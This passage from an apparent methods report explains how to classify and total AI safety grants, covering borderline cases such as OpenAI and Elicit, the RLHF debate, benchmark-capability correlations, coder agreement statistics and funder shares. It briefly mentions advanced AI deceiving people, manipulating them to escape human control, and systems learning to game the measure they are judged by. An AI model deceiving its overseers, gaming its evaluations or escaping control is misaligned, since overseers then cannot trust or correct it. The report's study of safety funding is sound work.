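| Interpretability | Detecting deception by advanced models | Explaining a refused loan to the applicant | Finding patterns in scientific data |
| Robustness | Blocking attacks that make a model help build weapons of mass destruction | Keeping a driverless car reliable in fog | Improving accuracy where errors do little harm |
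| Chatbots and children | Studying manipulation by advanced AI, with children as one test case | Preventing chatbots from encouraging self-harm | Using chatbots as tutors |

Humanity AI's $10 million *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invites audits that check whether AI systems work as intended, evaluations that focus on overlooked communities, and campaigns against workplace surveillance. Most of these would count as AI safety funding only under the broad rule. The call also invites new datasets and community-controlled AI infrastructure, which may not aim to prevent harm at all, so the $10 million shouldn't be added to the broad total as one sum. Awards range from $75,000 to $1 million, so there will be between 10 and 133 grants, which is few enough to review individually.

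Interpretability grants are harder to classify because the same tool can serve both purposes. Roytburg and Miller suggest using methods from safety research for the deep audits that ethics researchers want. A grant to develop such a method should count under both the narrow and broad rules if the researchers mainly aim to control advanced systems, but only under the broad rule if they mainly aim to make current systems accountable. If they give both aims equal weight, the whole grant goes in the broad total and the narrow total needs bounds. If a grant is described only as "understanding neural networks", that isn't enough for either total, so someone has to read the grantee's own account.

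A useful test for robustness grants is what happens when the system fails. Improving image recognition in bad weather is safety work for a driverless car but ordinary engineering for an app that sorts holiday photos. Many academic grants have no stated use, and these belong in the unclassified list unless the grantee's proposal or papers give a safety reason. A grant to keep a lending model fair as its customers change counts only under the broad rule, even if driverless cars use the same method to stay on the road.

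Grants to reduce chatbots' harm to children clearly count under the broad rule but not the narrow one. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm is unsafe, but the harm isn't a global catastrophe. Leaving these grants out of the narrow total doesn't imply that the harm matters less. Grants to study the underlying behavior are harder to classify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list emotional over-reliance on AI among ethics topics and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, among safety topics. One project could easily cover both. It should count under the narrow rule only if its main purpose is to prevent something much larger, such as advanced AI manipulating people to escape human control.

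## Research that may also advance AI capabilities

Some grants meant to reduce the risks from AI also pay for work that makes AI systems more capable. The largest early example is the $30 million in general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years, that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenAI in March 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. But Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in AI research.

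Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from a partnership rather than from the work the money would pay for. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy thought that the few organizations at the front of AI research would strongly influence how much safety research got done, and it wanted to be close to one of them. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. At renewal, it planned to ask whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing risk, or was at least becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help.

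The tests described earlier give different answers for this grant:

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's label | Potential risks from advanced AI | Counts in full |
| Grantee's identity | A laboratory doing mostly general AI research | Fails both rules |
| Stated purpose | General support, plus a partnership on safety and governance | Unclear |
| Intended risk reduction | Influence over how a leading laboratory handles risk | Counts in full under the narrow rule |

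The conflict appears even in Good Ventures' short record of the grant, which mentions both the general research and the partnership. By default, general support is classified by the grantee's main work, which would exclude the $30 million. But a funder's published reasons for a particular grant can override that default, and the reasons for this one are long and specific. The board seat that came with this grant is a good reason to let them override it. A donation to OpenAI without a board seat would follow the default and fail both rules.

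Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI should count as AI safety funding because a funding total measures what donors gave to reduce risk, and Open Philanthropy gave this money for that reason. The best argument against counting it is that OpenAI could spend the money on anything, and the record doesn't show how much went to safety. That would be a strong reason to leave the grant out of a count of safety research.

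The decision greatly changes the funding total for 2017. Farquhar forecast $9.09 million for the whole field that year, which can't have included even one year's installment of $10 million. Adding one installment brings the total to $19.09 million, and adding the whole $30 million grant in its award year brings it to $39.09 million.

### Elicit, Epoch AI and Schmidt Sciences

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit laboratory, to build a research assistant called Elicit. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) describes Elicit as a contribution to reducing alignment risk through "process-based systems", which are AI systems whose reasoning people supervise at each step, not just at the final result. Ought argued that such systems would be safer in the long run because a system judged only on results may learn to game the measure.

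The update doesn't give the grant's area, but its totals strongly suggest that it was AI. The money came through regrantors, people to whom the fund had given budgets to spend. By June they had given $11 million to AI and only $4 million to "epistemic institutions", the other obvious category for a reasoning tool. The Ought grant was more than $4 million, so it was probably counted as AI and made up almost half of that total. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* includes it among the fund's AI safety grants, where it accounts for 16% of the estimated $32 million.

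Ought accepted that Elicit could make a "non-zero contribution to ML capabilities", but expected it to lower existential risk overall by improving people's thinking about the risks and moving machine learning toward systems that are easier to align. It also acknowledged that it wasn't yet serving safety researchers very well. Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users at the time. After leaving Ought to become a public benefit corporation, Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users, including researchers at OpenAI, and $9 million in seed funding. That funding is not included in the main total because it was an equity investment.

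Earlier grants to Ought are easier to classify because they paid for research. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018) records $525,000 under the AI label. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) records another $1,593,333, after $1 million in 2019. It describes Ought's research on factored cognition (splitting a hard question into smaller ones) as relevant to alignment. These three grants, worth $3.1 million, count under the narrow rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) records $358,000 in general support and describes Ought as a "product-driven research lab". By then Ought had moved toward a product, but its stated reasons still concerned alignment.

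Epoch AI measures AI progress through benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and data on how companies develop models. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was renewing its funding for Epoch with $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round.

Epoch's grants arguably count as safety funding because governments and the public can't prepare for capabilities they don't know about. Berger and Oehlsen's safety strategy includes research on predicting benchmark scores and on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. But developers can also use the benchmarks that inform governments as targets. The renewal also funds new programs on the economics of AI, some of which may have little to do with catastrophe.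 The grant's main purpose still seems to be the visibility that Berger and Oehlsen describe, so it should count under the narrow rule unless Epoch publishes a budget that suggests otherwise.

Interpretability and robustness grants have a weaker link to capabilities. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, $2.6 million for interpretability research in 2023. Such research could help detect deception, but it could also help engineers find out why a model performs badly. Robustness research can also make products more useful. Some funders screen for relevance to safety. The FTX Future Fund gave $30,000 for robustness prizes at a computer vision conference, in a contest that favored papers relevant to long-term threats. That criterion is better evidence that a grant is meant for safety than the word "robustness" in a title.

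Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, but that its wider AI work leans toward beneficial uses and accelerating capabilities. Manifund also estimates that only about two of the 11 staff listed under AI and advanced computing work on safety, so safety is probably a small part of Schmidt Sciences' AI giving. Counting all of that giving as safety funding would be a serious error. The funder's program label is a good place to start, but the program is now called "Science of Trustworthy AI", so a search for "AI safety" could miss its newer grants.

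### The dispute over human feedback

The longest-running argument about safety research that improves products concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017, the first year of Open Philanthropy's grant to the lab. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

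Christiano defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has tried the basic solutions and seen how they fail. He adds that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and caused a more abrupt change later.

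Christiano thinks companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway, and that simpler training on good examples works nearly as well. His wild guess is that his involvement in RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure replied that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact mostly to OpenAI's having trained it as a conversational assistant for ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models already were.

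The evidence in the exchange doesn't settle who was right. OpenAI had trained one version of its earlier text model on highly rated examples and the next with RLHF, but other commenters pointed out that the two might also have differed in their data, so comparing them may not show the effect of RLHF. Habryka later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

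Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on ChatGPT's overall effect. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought each of those dollars sped up AI several times as much as the average dollar of AI investment. They still disagreed about how much of this to attribute to RLHF research done years earlier.

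Two well-informed people therefore still disagreed about the effect of one of the field's best-known methods after the product was on sale. They disagreed much less about motive, since Habryka accepted that some of the people who developed RLHF did so for safety reasons. Christiano also warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and wanted each project to explain which important failure it addresses. That standard is useful for coding grants, because a record that mentions only "human feedback" doesn't establish a safety purpose.

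### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A more systematic way to separate safety from capability is to check whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) did this for dozens of models. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

They first gave each model a capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They adjusted the results so that every test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. If b₁ to b₁₂ are a model's adjusted results and v₁ to v₁₂ are the weights, then:

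Capability score = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + v₁₂b₁₂

Across 26 chat models, this single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

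| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions, for research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting computer-generated attacks | GCG | −28.4% |
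| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, and a benchmark's topic was often a poor guide to whether it did. In robustness, for example, an older test of language understanding had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had negative correlations. The choice of metric could matter just as much. Among measures of whether models know how confident to be, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another had 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often, so better models do well on it even if they are no better at judging their own confidence.

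Later work supports the warning but makes a simple pass or fail for each benchmark look less reliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. R-Judge's headline score correlated at 0.76 with a broad knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. The sample of models also mattered, because the 0.16 correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested. The headline score also has a flaw unrelated to capability, since a model that called every record unsafe would get 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

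Safety may not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed results for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three separate abilities. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covered 56 benchmarks, also found that tests of the same capability tended to rank models alike, but tests of the same safety concept did not. Low agreement doesn't mean that the tests are bad, since a concept such as fairness may have several parts.

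None of these methods can determine whether a grant counts. They need scores from many models, and a grant to pay researchers or train students doesn't produce any. They also compare different models, while a research grant often pays for a technique to make a given model safer. A new technique might make every model more truthful without making any more capable, even though more capable models already do better on TruthfulQA.

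Even a grant for a benchmark could be miscoded this way. GPQA was designed partly for experiments in supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, so a grant for it could pass the narrow rule. Yet its correlation with capability is 77.7%, and Wang and colleagues used it as a measure of capability. WMDP's correlation is even stronger but negative, because more capable models know more that could help someone build a weapon. A rule that excluded every benchmark closely related to capability would therefore exclude a test of the knowledge that safety researchers worry about. Ren and colleagues did not measure a correlation for interpretability, because they left out areas without well-established benchmarks.

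### Coding by intent, by effect or with a flag

There are three plausible rulings for a grant that may advance capabilities, and they need very different evidence.

| Ruling | What the counter needs | Can grant records alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Count by intent | The purpose given by the funder or grantee | Usually, if the description is specific |
| Count by likely effect | A forecast of the work's effects on safety and capabilities | No |
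| Count by intent and flag | The purpose, plus signs that the work improves or measures general AI systems | Often, with a look at the grantee's website |

Classifying grants by intent is the most practical method, but it favors grants with well-worded descriptions. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, though they don't estimate how often this happens. Whoever is counting the grants can reduce the problem by checking whether the grantee's papers give the same safety reason as the grant description.

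Coding grants by effect would deal with misleading descriptions, and it is closer to what many donors care about. But coders would have to settle disputes like the one between Christiano and Habryka for every grant, and two careful coders would often disagree. They would also have to decide how to treat a grant that increased risk. Subtracting OpenAI's $30 million from the total would make little sense, since Open Philanthropy did give the money. Partial weights can divide a center's budget between AI and pandemics, but they don't help much with Elicit, where the same work served both alignment and a commercial product.

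Including the grant with a flag is the best of the three because it keeps the judgment about capabilities separate from the decision to count. The codebook could put it this way:

- Count the grant under the narrow or broad rule according to its stated purpose, as usual.
- Treat general support to an AI developer as general AI research, which fails both rules, unless the funder's published reasons for that grant show a safety purpose.
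- Flag a counted grant if a company that cared only about better AI products would probably pay for the same work.
- Publish the total with and without the flagged grants.

Under the narrow rule, the grants to OpenAI, to Ought for Elicit, and to Epoch AI in 2026 would count but be flagged. EleutherAI's interpretability grant would count without a flag, unless its proposal described a way to improve performance. Each of Schmidt Sciences' 27 projects needs a separate decision. If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, that is a good reason to flag the benchmark's grant, but not to exclude it.

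The three flagged grants total $103 million, of which $98 million came from the largest funder. Three prominent cases can't show what share of the whole field would be flagged, but they suggest that leaving out flagged grants would lower the largest funder's share.

Each flag should have a date, because work can turn out to be more useful to companies than anyone expected. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training AI with expensive human ratings was impractical. Someone coding a grant for that research at the time would have had little reason to flag it. After ChatGPT, the same person would add a flag but leave the grant's amount and category unchanged.

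## Coding the grants consistently

Written rulings help only if two people who read the same record usually reach the same answer. Anyone adding up grants can test this before coding thousands of them:

1. Draft the codebook, with examples of grants that fall on each side of every ruling.
2. Have two people code the same pilot sample of about 200 grants without seeing each other's answers.
3. Measure how often they agree before they discuss any of the grants.
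4. Settle the disputes, with a third person deciding where the two can't agree.
5. Revise the codebook and repeat the test on new grants.
6. Code the rest.
7. Publish every code with a one-sentence reason, the date and the version of the codebook.

Health researchers already code grants in a similar way. In *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts* (Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues, 2026), coders attended three training sessions, practiced on sample cases and had to reach 90% agreement before working alone. Two people then coded each abstract and resolved their differences by discussion. Experience also helps. In a pilot for *When AI Meets Science* (2026), undergraduates took 1.1 minutes per abstract, twice as long as researchers, and were less accurate.

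The pilot should include some ambiguous records. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research* is a $610,000 grant labeled "Forecasting". The title could mean forecasting what AI will do or building AI that makes forecasts, and only the first sounds much like safety work. Two careful coders who read only the title could easily disagree, so the codebook should require coders to check the grantee's website whenever a title has two readings.

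Revising the coding instructions can fix one error and cause another. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) reports three pilot rounds in which GPT-4, a language model, sorted education grants into theoretical, practical and balanced. In the first round, it wrongly called 15.8% of the grants balanced, mostly because their abstracts used both kinds of vocabulary. The researchers then required balanced grants to link theory and practice explicitly, which cut the error to 6.9%. But GPT-4 now classified some practical projects as theoretical because they mentioned measurement, so the researchers revised the instructions again. Human coders could similarly count a grant as AI safety funding just because it mentions both "AI" and "safety".

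### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two coders who guessed would still agree on some grants. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of grants on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders go through 200 grants with these results:

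| | Coder B includes | Coder B excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A includes | 110 | 15 |
| Coder A excludes | 15 | 60 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 grants, or 85%. Each coder includes 125 grants (62.5%) and excludes 75 (37.5%). If their choices were unrelated, both would include a grant 0.625 × 0.625 = 39.1% of the time and both would exclude it 0.375 × 0.375 = 14.1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 53.1%, and:

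κ = (0.85 − 0.531) ÷ (1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.68

Some guides call that level of agreement "substantial". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes McHugh's stricter scale, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate" and 0.80 to 0.90 is "strong". The stricter scale seems right for a funding total, since the coders disagree on about one grant in seven.

The 30 disputed grants are more useful than the score. If 20 of them are general support for policy think tanks, the codebook probably lacks a clear ruling on think tanks. A ruling that led both coders to count half of those 20 as AI safety funding and exclude the other half would raise agreement to 95% and kappa to 0.89. The coders would have to confirm this on new grants, because they could remember the answers for the old ones.

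Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly every grant belongs in the same category. Suppose the 200 grants all come from an AI safety fund, and the coders both include 165, both exclude 5 and split evenly on 30. They still agree on 85%, but kappa falls to 0.17. In *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), two language models judged whether AI safety or ethics was a main goal of papers that had passed a first screening. The models agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, partly because 77% of the papers passed this second screening. It is best to publish the full two-by-two table along with kappa.

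Kappa is also of little use for judging whether the total is too high or too low. If coder A had included all 30 disputed grants and coder B none, kappa would have been 0.69, almost the same as before. But coder A would have counted 30 more grants than coder B, whereas in the original case both counted 125.

Cohen's kappa works for two coders who put each grant in exactly one category. Fleiss' kappa allows more coders. Some codebooks let a grant belong to several categories, such as AI and biosecurity. For these, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) provides a method that calculates observed and chance agreement for each category and then pools them. The method can give some categories more weight than others, which is different from weighting grants by size.

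### Double-coding the large grants

All of these measures give a $5,000 travel grant the same weight as the $55 million grant that launched CSET. Suppose two coders classify 200 grants and disagree only about CSET's, and the other 199 average $200,000. The coders agree on 99.5% of the grants but on only 42% of the money.

Two people should code every large grant, and a second person should check a random sample of the small ones. If 100 of 1,000 grants exceed $1 million, the second coder could read those 100 and a random 200 of the other 900, for a total of 300 instead of 1,000. If the coders disagree on 20 of the 200 small grants, the disagreement rate for all small grants is probably between 7% and 15%.

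The right size cutoff for double-coding depends on the data. One way to set it is to double-code grants from the largest down until they make up, say, 80% of the money. The published file should also list every large grant that the two coders first disagreed about, since a reader may reasonably prefer the other answer.

### What language models get right and wrong

The funding database Trace shows why people want to automate this work. It draws on about two dozen sources, and *Announcing Trace* says automated processes regularly collect new data from most of them. Manifund warns that the database's cause tags "are mostly done by AI and may be inaccurate", but doesn't give an error rate. The underlying records may also contain errors, since the creator of one source, the Donations List Website, describes its data as preliminary and not fully vetted.

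Anyone can download Trace's grants and submit corrections, so an outsider could measure the error rate by coding a random sample without looking at the tags. At 0.55 to 1.1 minutes per record, the pace in the pilot mentioned above, reading all 4,900 grants would take only 45 to 90 hours. Checking grantees' websites would add a lot of time, but the AI safety field is still small enough for people to check most of its funding themselves.

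Recent research on US government grants gives some idea of how accurate a model might be. Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, scored mental health grants on six research domains. Coute, Toy and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, used a model to decide which grants counted as research on blood clots in veins, so they could add up the funding. The table compares their results with those for the education grants.

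| Grants | Model | Human check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,897 on mental health | GPT-4 Turbo | 150 abstracts per domain, one blind reader | Kappa of 0.64 to 0.83 |
| 2,130 from a search for blood clots | GPT-4o mini | 163 grants, two readers | Kappa of 0.71 with the model, 0.95 between the readers |
| 8,642 on education | GPT-4, with human review of hard cases | 600 grants, two blind readers | 87%, kappa of 0.80 |

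The blood-clot study is the closest parallel to an AI safety count, and its result is the least reassuring. Its two readers agreed almost perfectly, using a list of ten reasons to include a grant and six to exclude one. Agreement fell to 0.71 when the model was added, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.6 between the model and each reader. Coute and colleagues still used the model's classifications for their ten-year total of $506.4 million. The kappa doesn't show whether that total is too high or too low.

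A model can also look as reliable as a person simply because people disagree with each other. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people agreed with a kappa of 0.68 when they sorted software engineering papers into three types, and the model's kappa with each of them was between 0.59 and 0.68. Reports of agreement between a model and a person should therefore also include the agreement between two people.

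Models do worst when categories overlap. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) tested ChatGPT on sorting legal cases into policy topics and found that its accuracy was 50% with no examples and 55% with definitions. For example, ChatGPT tended to assign labor disputes in the entertainment industry to "Labor", where the human coders had chosen "Culture". Grants for AI policy, biosecurity and safety overlap similarly.

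Most of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably do better. But researchers would still have to decide what counts as AI safety. Silva provided the definitions and calls them the study's main design decision. Silva's definition of safety covered highly capable systems and put the robustness of ordinary ones in another category. Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly, and Silva attributes much of the difference between the two classifications to these definitions.

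Leaving out the definition can lead to serious errors. *What good AI in government actually looks like* (Noveck, 2026) describes how US officials used ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to cancel in 2025. They asked it whether each grant related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining the term. ChatGPT classified a documentary about Jewish women in slave labor during the Holocaust as related. Asking a model whether a grant relates at all to AI safety, without defining AI safety, would risk similar errors.

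If a language model codes the grants, each prompt should include the whole codebook and a single grant record, ask for the phrase that supports the answer, and allow "unclear" as an answer. Researchers should first remove any sentence that gives the funder's label. Many Open Philanthropy descriptions end by placing the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and the model may just repeat that label. It would then identify AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, more often than similar grants from other funders.

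Unclear cases should go to a person. For the education grants, the researchers sent 961 uncertain cases through a second round with GPT-4, and people then reviewed the 280 that remained. The two human reviewers agreed on 83% of these, and 28 grants never got a label. Reviewers also rejected 11 of 150 high-confidence labels from the model.

Another option is to run several models and accept an answer only when enough of them agree, as *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) did with abstracts of medical trials. This catches some errors, but not those that the models share. Silva had a person check only the labels on which two models disagreed. The person sided with the main model in 73% of these cases, but any errors the two models shared went unchecked. Running one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. Repeated runs in *Science or advocacy?* agreed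 with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.98, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Correcting the total for misclassified money

If people check a sample of a model's decisions, they can estimate how far its errors distort the total. This takes two numbers, both measured in dollars rather than grants:

- Precision is the share of the money the model included that really belongs in the total.
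- Recall is the share of the money that really belongs in the total that the model included.

The corrected total is then:

Corrected total = included money × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the model counts $500 million in grants as AI safety funding, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75. Then $450 million of that is correctly included. This is 75% of what the model should have included, so the true total is about $600 million. The model missed $150 million and wrongly included $50 million, so its total is $100 million too low.

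The same arithmetic works on the grant counts in the education study. GPT-4 called 141 of the 600 checked grants balanced, with a precision of 0.872 and a recall of 0.759. The formula gives 162, which is the number the human readers had put in that category.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because a person only has to check a sample of the grants the model included. Estimating recall also requires a sample of the grants it rejected, which may be far more numerous. Suppose a model rejects 10,000 small grants, and a person checks 200 of them and finds two that should have counted. If the missed grants average $100,000, the best estimate is that the model missed $10 million, but the plausible range is about $3 million to $36 million. In the $500 million example, a recall between 0.70 and 0.80 would put the corrected total between $563 million and $643 million, so the total should come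 with a range.

The correction works best for small grants, because people can classify the large ones individually. If they have confirmed $300 million in large grants, and the model includes another $200 million in small ones with the same precision and recall as before, the corrected figure for small grants is $240 million and the total is $540 million.

The correction doesn't identify the missing grants, and it assumes that the human answers are right. Precision and recall may also differ between funders, especially if some write much better descriptions than others. Using one correction for every funder could therefore give an accurate total but the wrong share for the largest funder.

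### Signs that the procedure is failing

Grants with thin descriptions are hard for both people and models to code. Open Philanthropy's grant *Carnegie Mellon University LLM Use Case Database* provided $266,805 to build a database of how people use large language models. Its description is about 70 words long and doesn't mention any harm the project might prevent. One coder might rely on the AI risk label and count the grant under the narrow rule, while another might exclude it as general research. In the education study, 18.6% of abstracts shorter than 100 words needed further review, compared with 9.4% of longer ones. If coders keep disagreeing about short records, they need more information about the grants, such as the funder's call for proposals, rather than another revision of the rule.

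A large "other" category in an AI safety count is a similar warning that the codebook might need another ruling. When Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) sorted projects by disease for *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, their model put 41.5% of them under "Other". Human review and new categories cut that to 17.7%.

Sorting the finished file by grantee will also expose inconsistent codes. If two foundations gave the same organization general support in the same year, both grants should normally have the same code. When they don't, the coder may have relied on the funders' labels or reputations. Different codes are fine when the grants pay for different work, as with SecureBio's AI benchmarks and its wastewater monitoring. Organization names may vary between databases, so someone has to standardize them before sorting.

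Coders can also start applying the rules differently as new grants arrive. A coder who has just read 50 grants about AI agents may include work that would have seemed irrelevant a month earlier. A change of method can also make the coding inconsistent. British health funders coded their grants by hand until 2018, then switched to automated coding from titles and abstracts. *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme* warns of possible variations between the two methods. Switching to a new language model partway through an AI safety count could similarly create a false trend.

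A simple test for drift is to mix 30 previously coded grants into each new batch without telling the coder. If the answers have changed, the coder should find out when the change began and recode everything from that point. If the new answers are better, the codebook should change too, and the coder should apply the new rule to the older grants.

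## Recalculating totals and funder shares

Counting another kind of grant raises the total, but it can raise or lower the largest funder's share. Including biosecurity grants, for example, would lead to a very different conclusion about how much the field depends on Coefficient Giving than including AI ethics grants would.

### When a new category raises the share

Suppose the largest funder gave F of a total T, so its share is F/T. A new ruling adds a category to which the largest funder gave a and everyone else gave b. The share becomes:

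New share = (F + a) ÷ (T + a + b)

This is higher than the old share if:

(F + a) ÷ (T + a + b) > F ÷ T

Multiplying both sides by T and by (T + a + b) gives FT + aT > FT + F(a + b). The FT terms cancel, and dividing what remains by T(a + b) leaves:

a ÷ (a + b) > F ÷ T

Adding a category raises the largest funder's share of the total only if that funder's share of the category is higher than its share of the grants already counted. For example, suppose a funder gave $70 million of the $100 million already counted. If a new category adds $10 million from that funder and $10 million from others, the funder's counted grants grow to $80 million, but its share falls from 70% to 67%.

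Removing a category lowers a funder's share of the total if the funder supplied a larger share of that category than of the whole field. Coefficient Giving supplied 95% of the money in the three grants flagged for possibly advancing AI capabilities. That is well above any plausible figure for its share of the field, so leaving those grants out would lower its share.

The effect of a ruling also depends on which other rulings have already been made. Adding a category in which the largest funder gave 70% of the money would raise that funder's share of the total if it were 67%, but lower it if it were 72%. Saying that counting a category such as governance "raises the share" therefore makes little sense without saying what else is in the total.

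Partial weights fit into the formula easily. If every grant in the category has the same weight w, then:

New share = (F + wa) ÷ (T + w(a + b))

A weight common to all grants cancels out of the condition for a rise, so it affects how far the share moves but not the direction. Weights that differ between funders can also change the direction. Suppose the largest funder gave $30 million to multi-risk centers and others gave $10 million. At any common weight, the largest funder supplies 75% of the category, so including it would raise a share of 72%. But if the counter gives the largest funder's grants a weight of one half and everyone else's a weight of 1, the weighted amounts are $15 million and $10 million. The largest funder then supplies only 60% of the category, and the share falls. Where weights vary from grant to grant, the counter should add up the weighted amounts separately for the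 largest funder and the others, and use those sums as a and b.

### Coefficient Giving's share in 2025

Manifund publishes the most complete recent table of giving by funder. These are its figures for 2025, as of November 1, 2026:

| Funder | 2025 giving | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI fund | $324.3 million | 189 listed grants |
| Coefficient Giving, GCR Opportunities Fund | $85.0 million | 43 listed grants, some not about AI |
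| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Money it directed for all causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | Its 2025 round, all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | All its grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | An estimate, mostly not itemized |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 AI safety projects |
| Manifund | $6 million | Donations through its platform |
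| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 20 listed grants |

The seven funders other than Coefficient Giving add up to $157.2 million. Four simple rules then give these shares:

| What counts | Coefficient Giving | Other funders | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fund only | $324.3 million | $157.2 million | $481.5 million | 67.4% |
| AI fund and GCR fund | $409.3 million | $157.2 million | $566.5 million | 72.3% |
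| Both funds and biosecurity | $474.3 million | $157.2 million | $631.5 million | 75.1% |
| Both funds and $100 million of AI ethics | $409.3 million | $257.2 million | $666.5 million | 61.4% |

The $100 million for ethics is one-fifth of Humanity AI's five-year pledge, not a record of grants made in 2025. The figure is also based on the assumption that Coefficient Giving gave nothing to ethics work.

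The GCR fund can be counted in part, since perhaps one-third to two-thirds of its 2025 money was specific to AI. Counting one-third gives a share of 69.2%, and counting two-thirds gives 70.8%. Replacing both database figures with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and field-building gives a similar share, 69.1%.

The biosecurity row is the least trustworthy of the four, because it adds $65 million from one funder and nothing new from anyone else. Any category will raise the largest funder's share if only that funder's grants are counted. With both funds counted, Coefficient Giving gave $2.60 for every dollar from the other funders, so adding its $65 million would leave its share unchanged if other philanthropists had given $25 million to biosecurity. If they gave more, counting the whole field would lower its share.

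SFF's biosecurity grants, roughly $2.6 million, are already in the table because its row covers all causes. Nobody seems to have added up what other biosecurity donors gave in 2025, but the total could plausibly be $25 million. The 75.1% figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate than as the result of a consistent rule.

### Problems with the table

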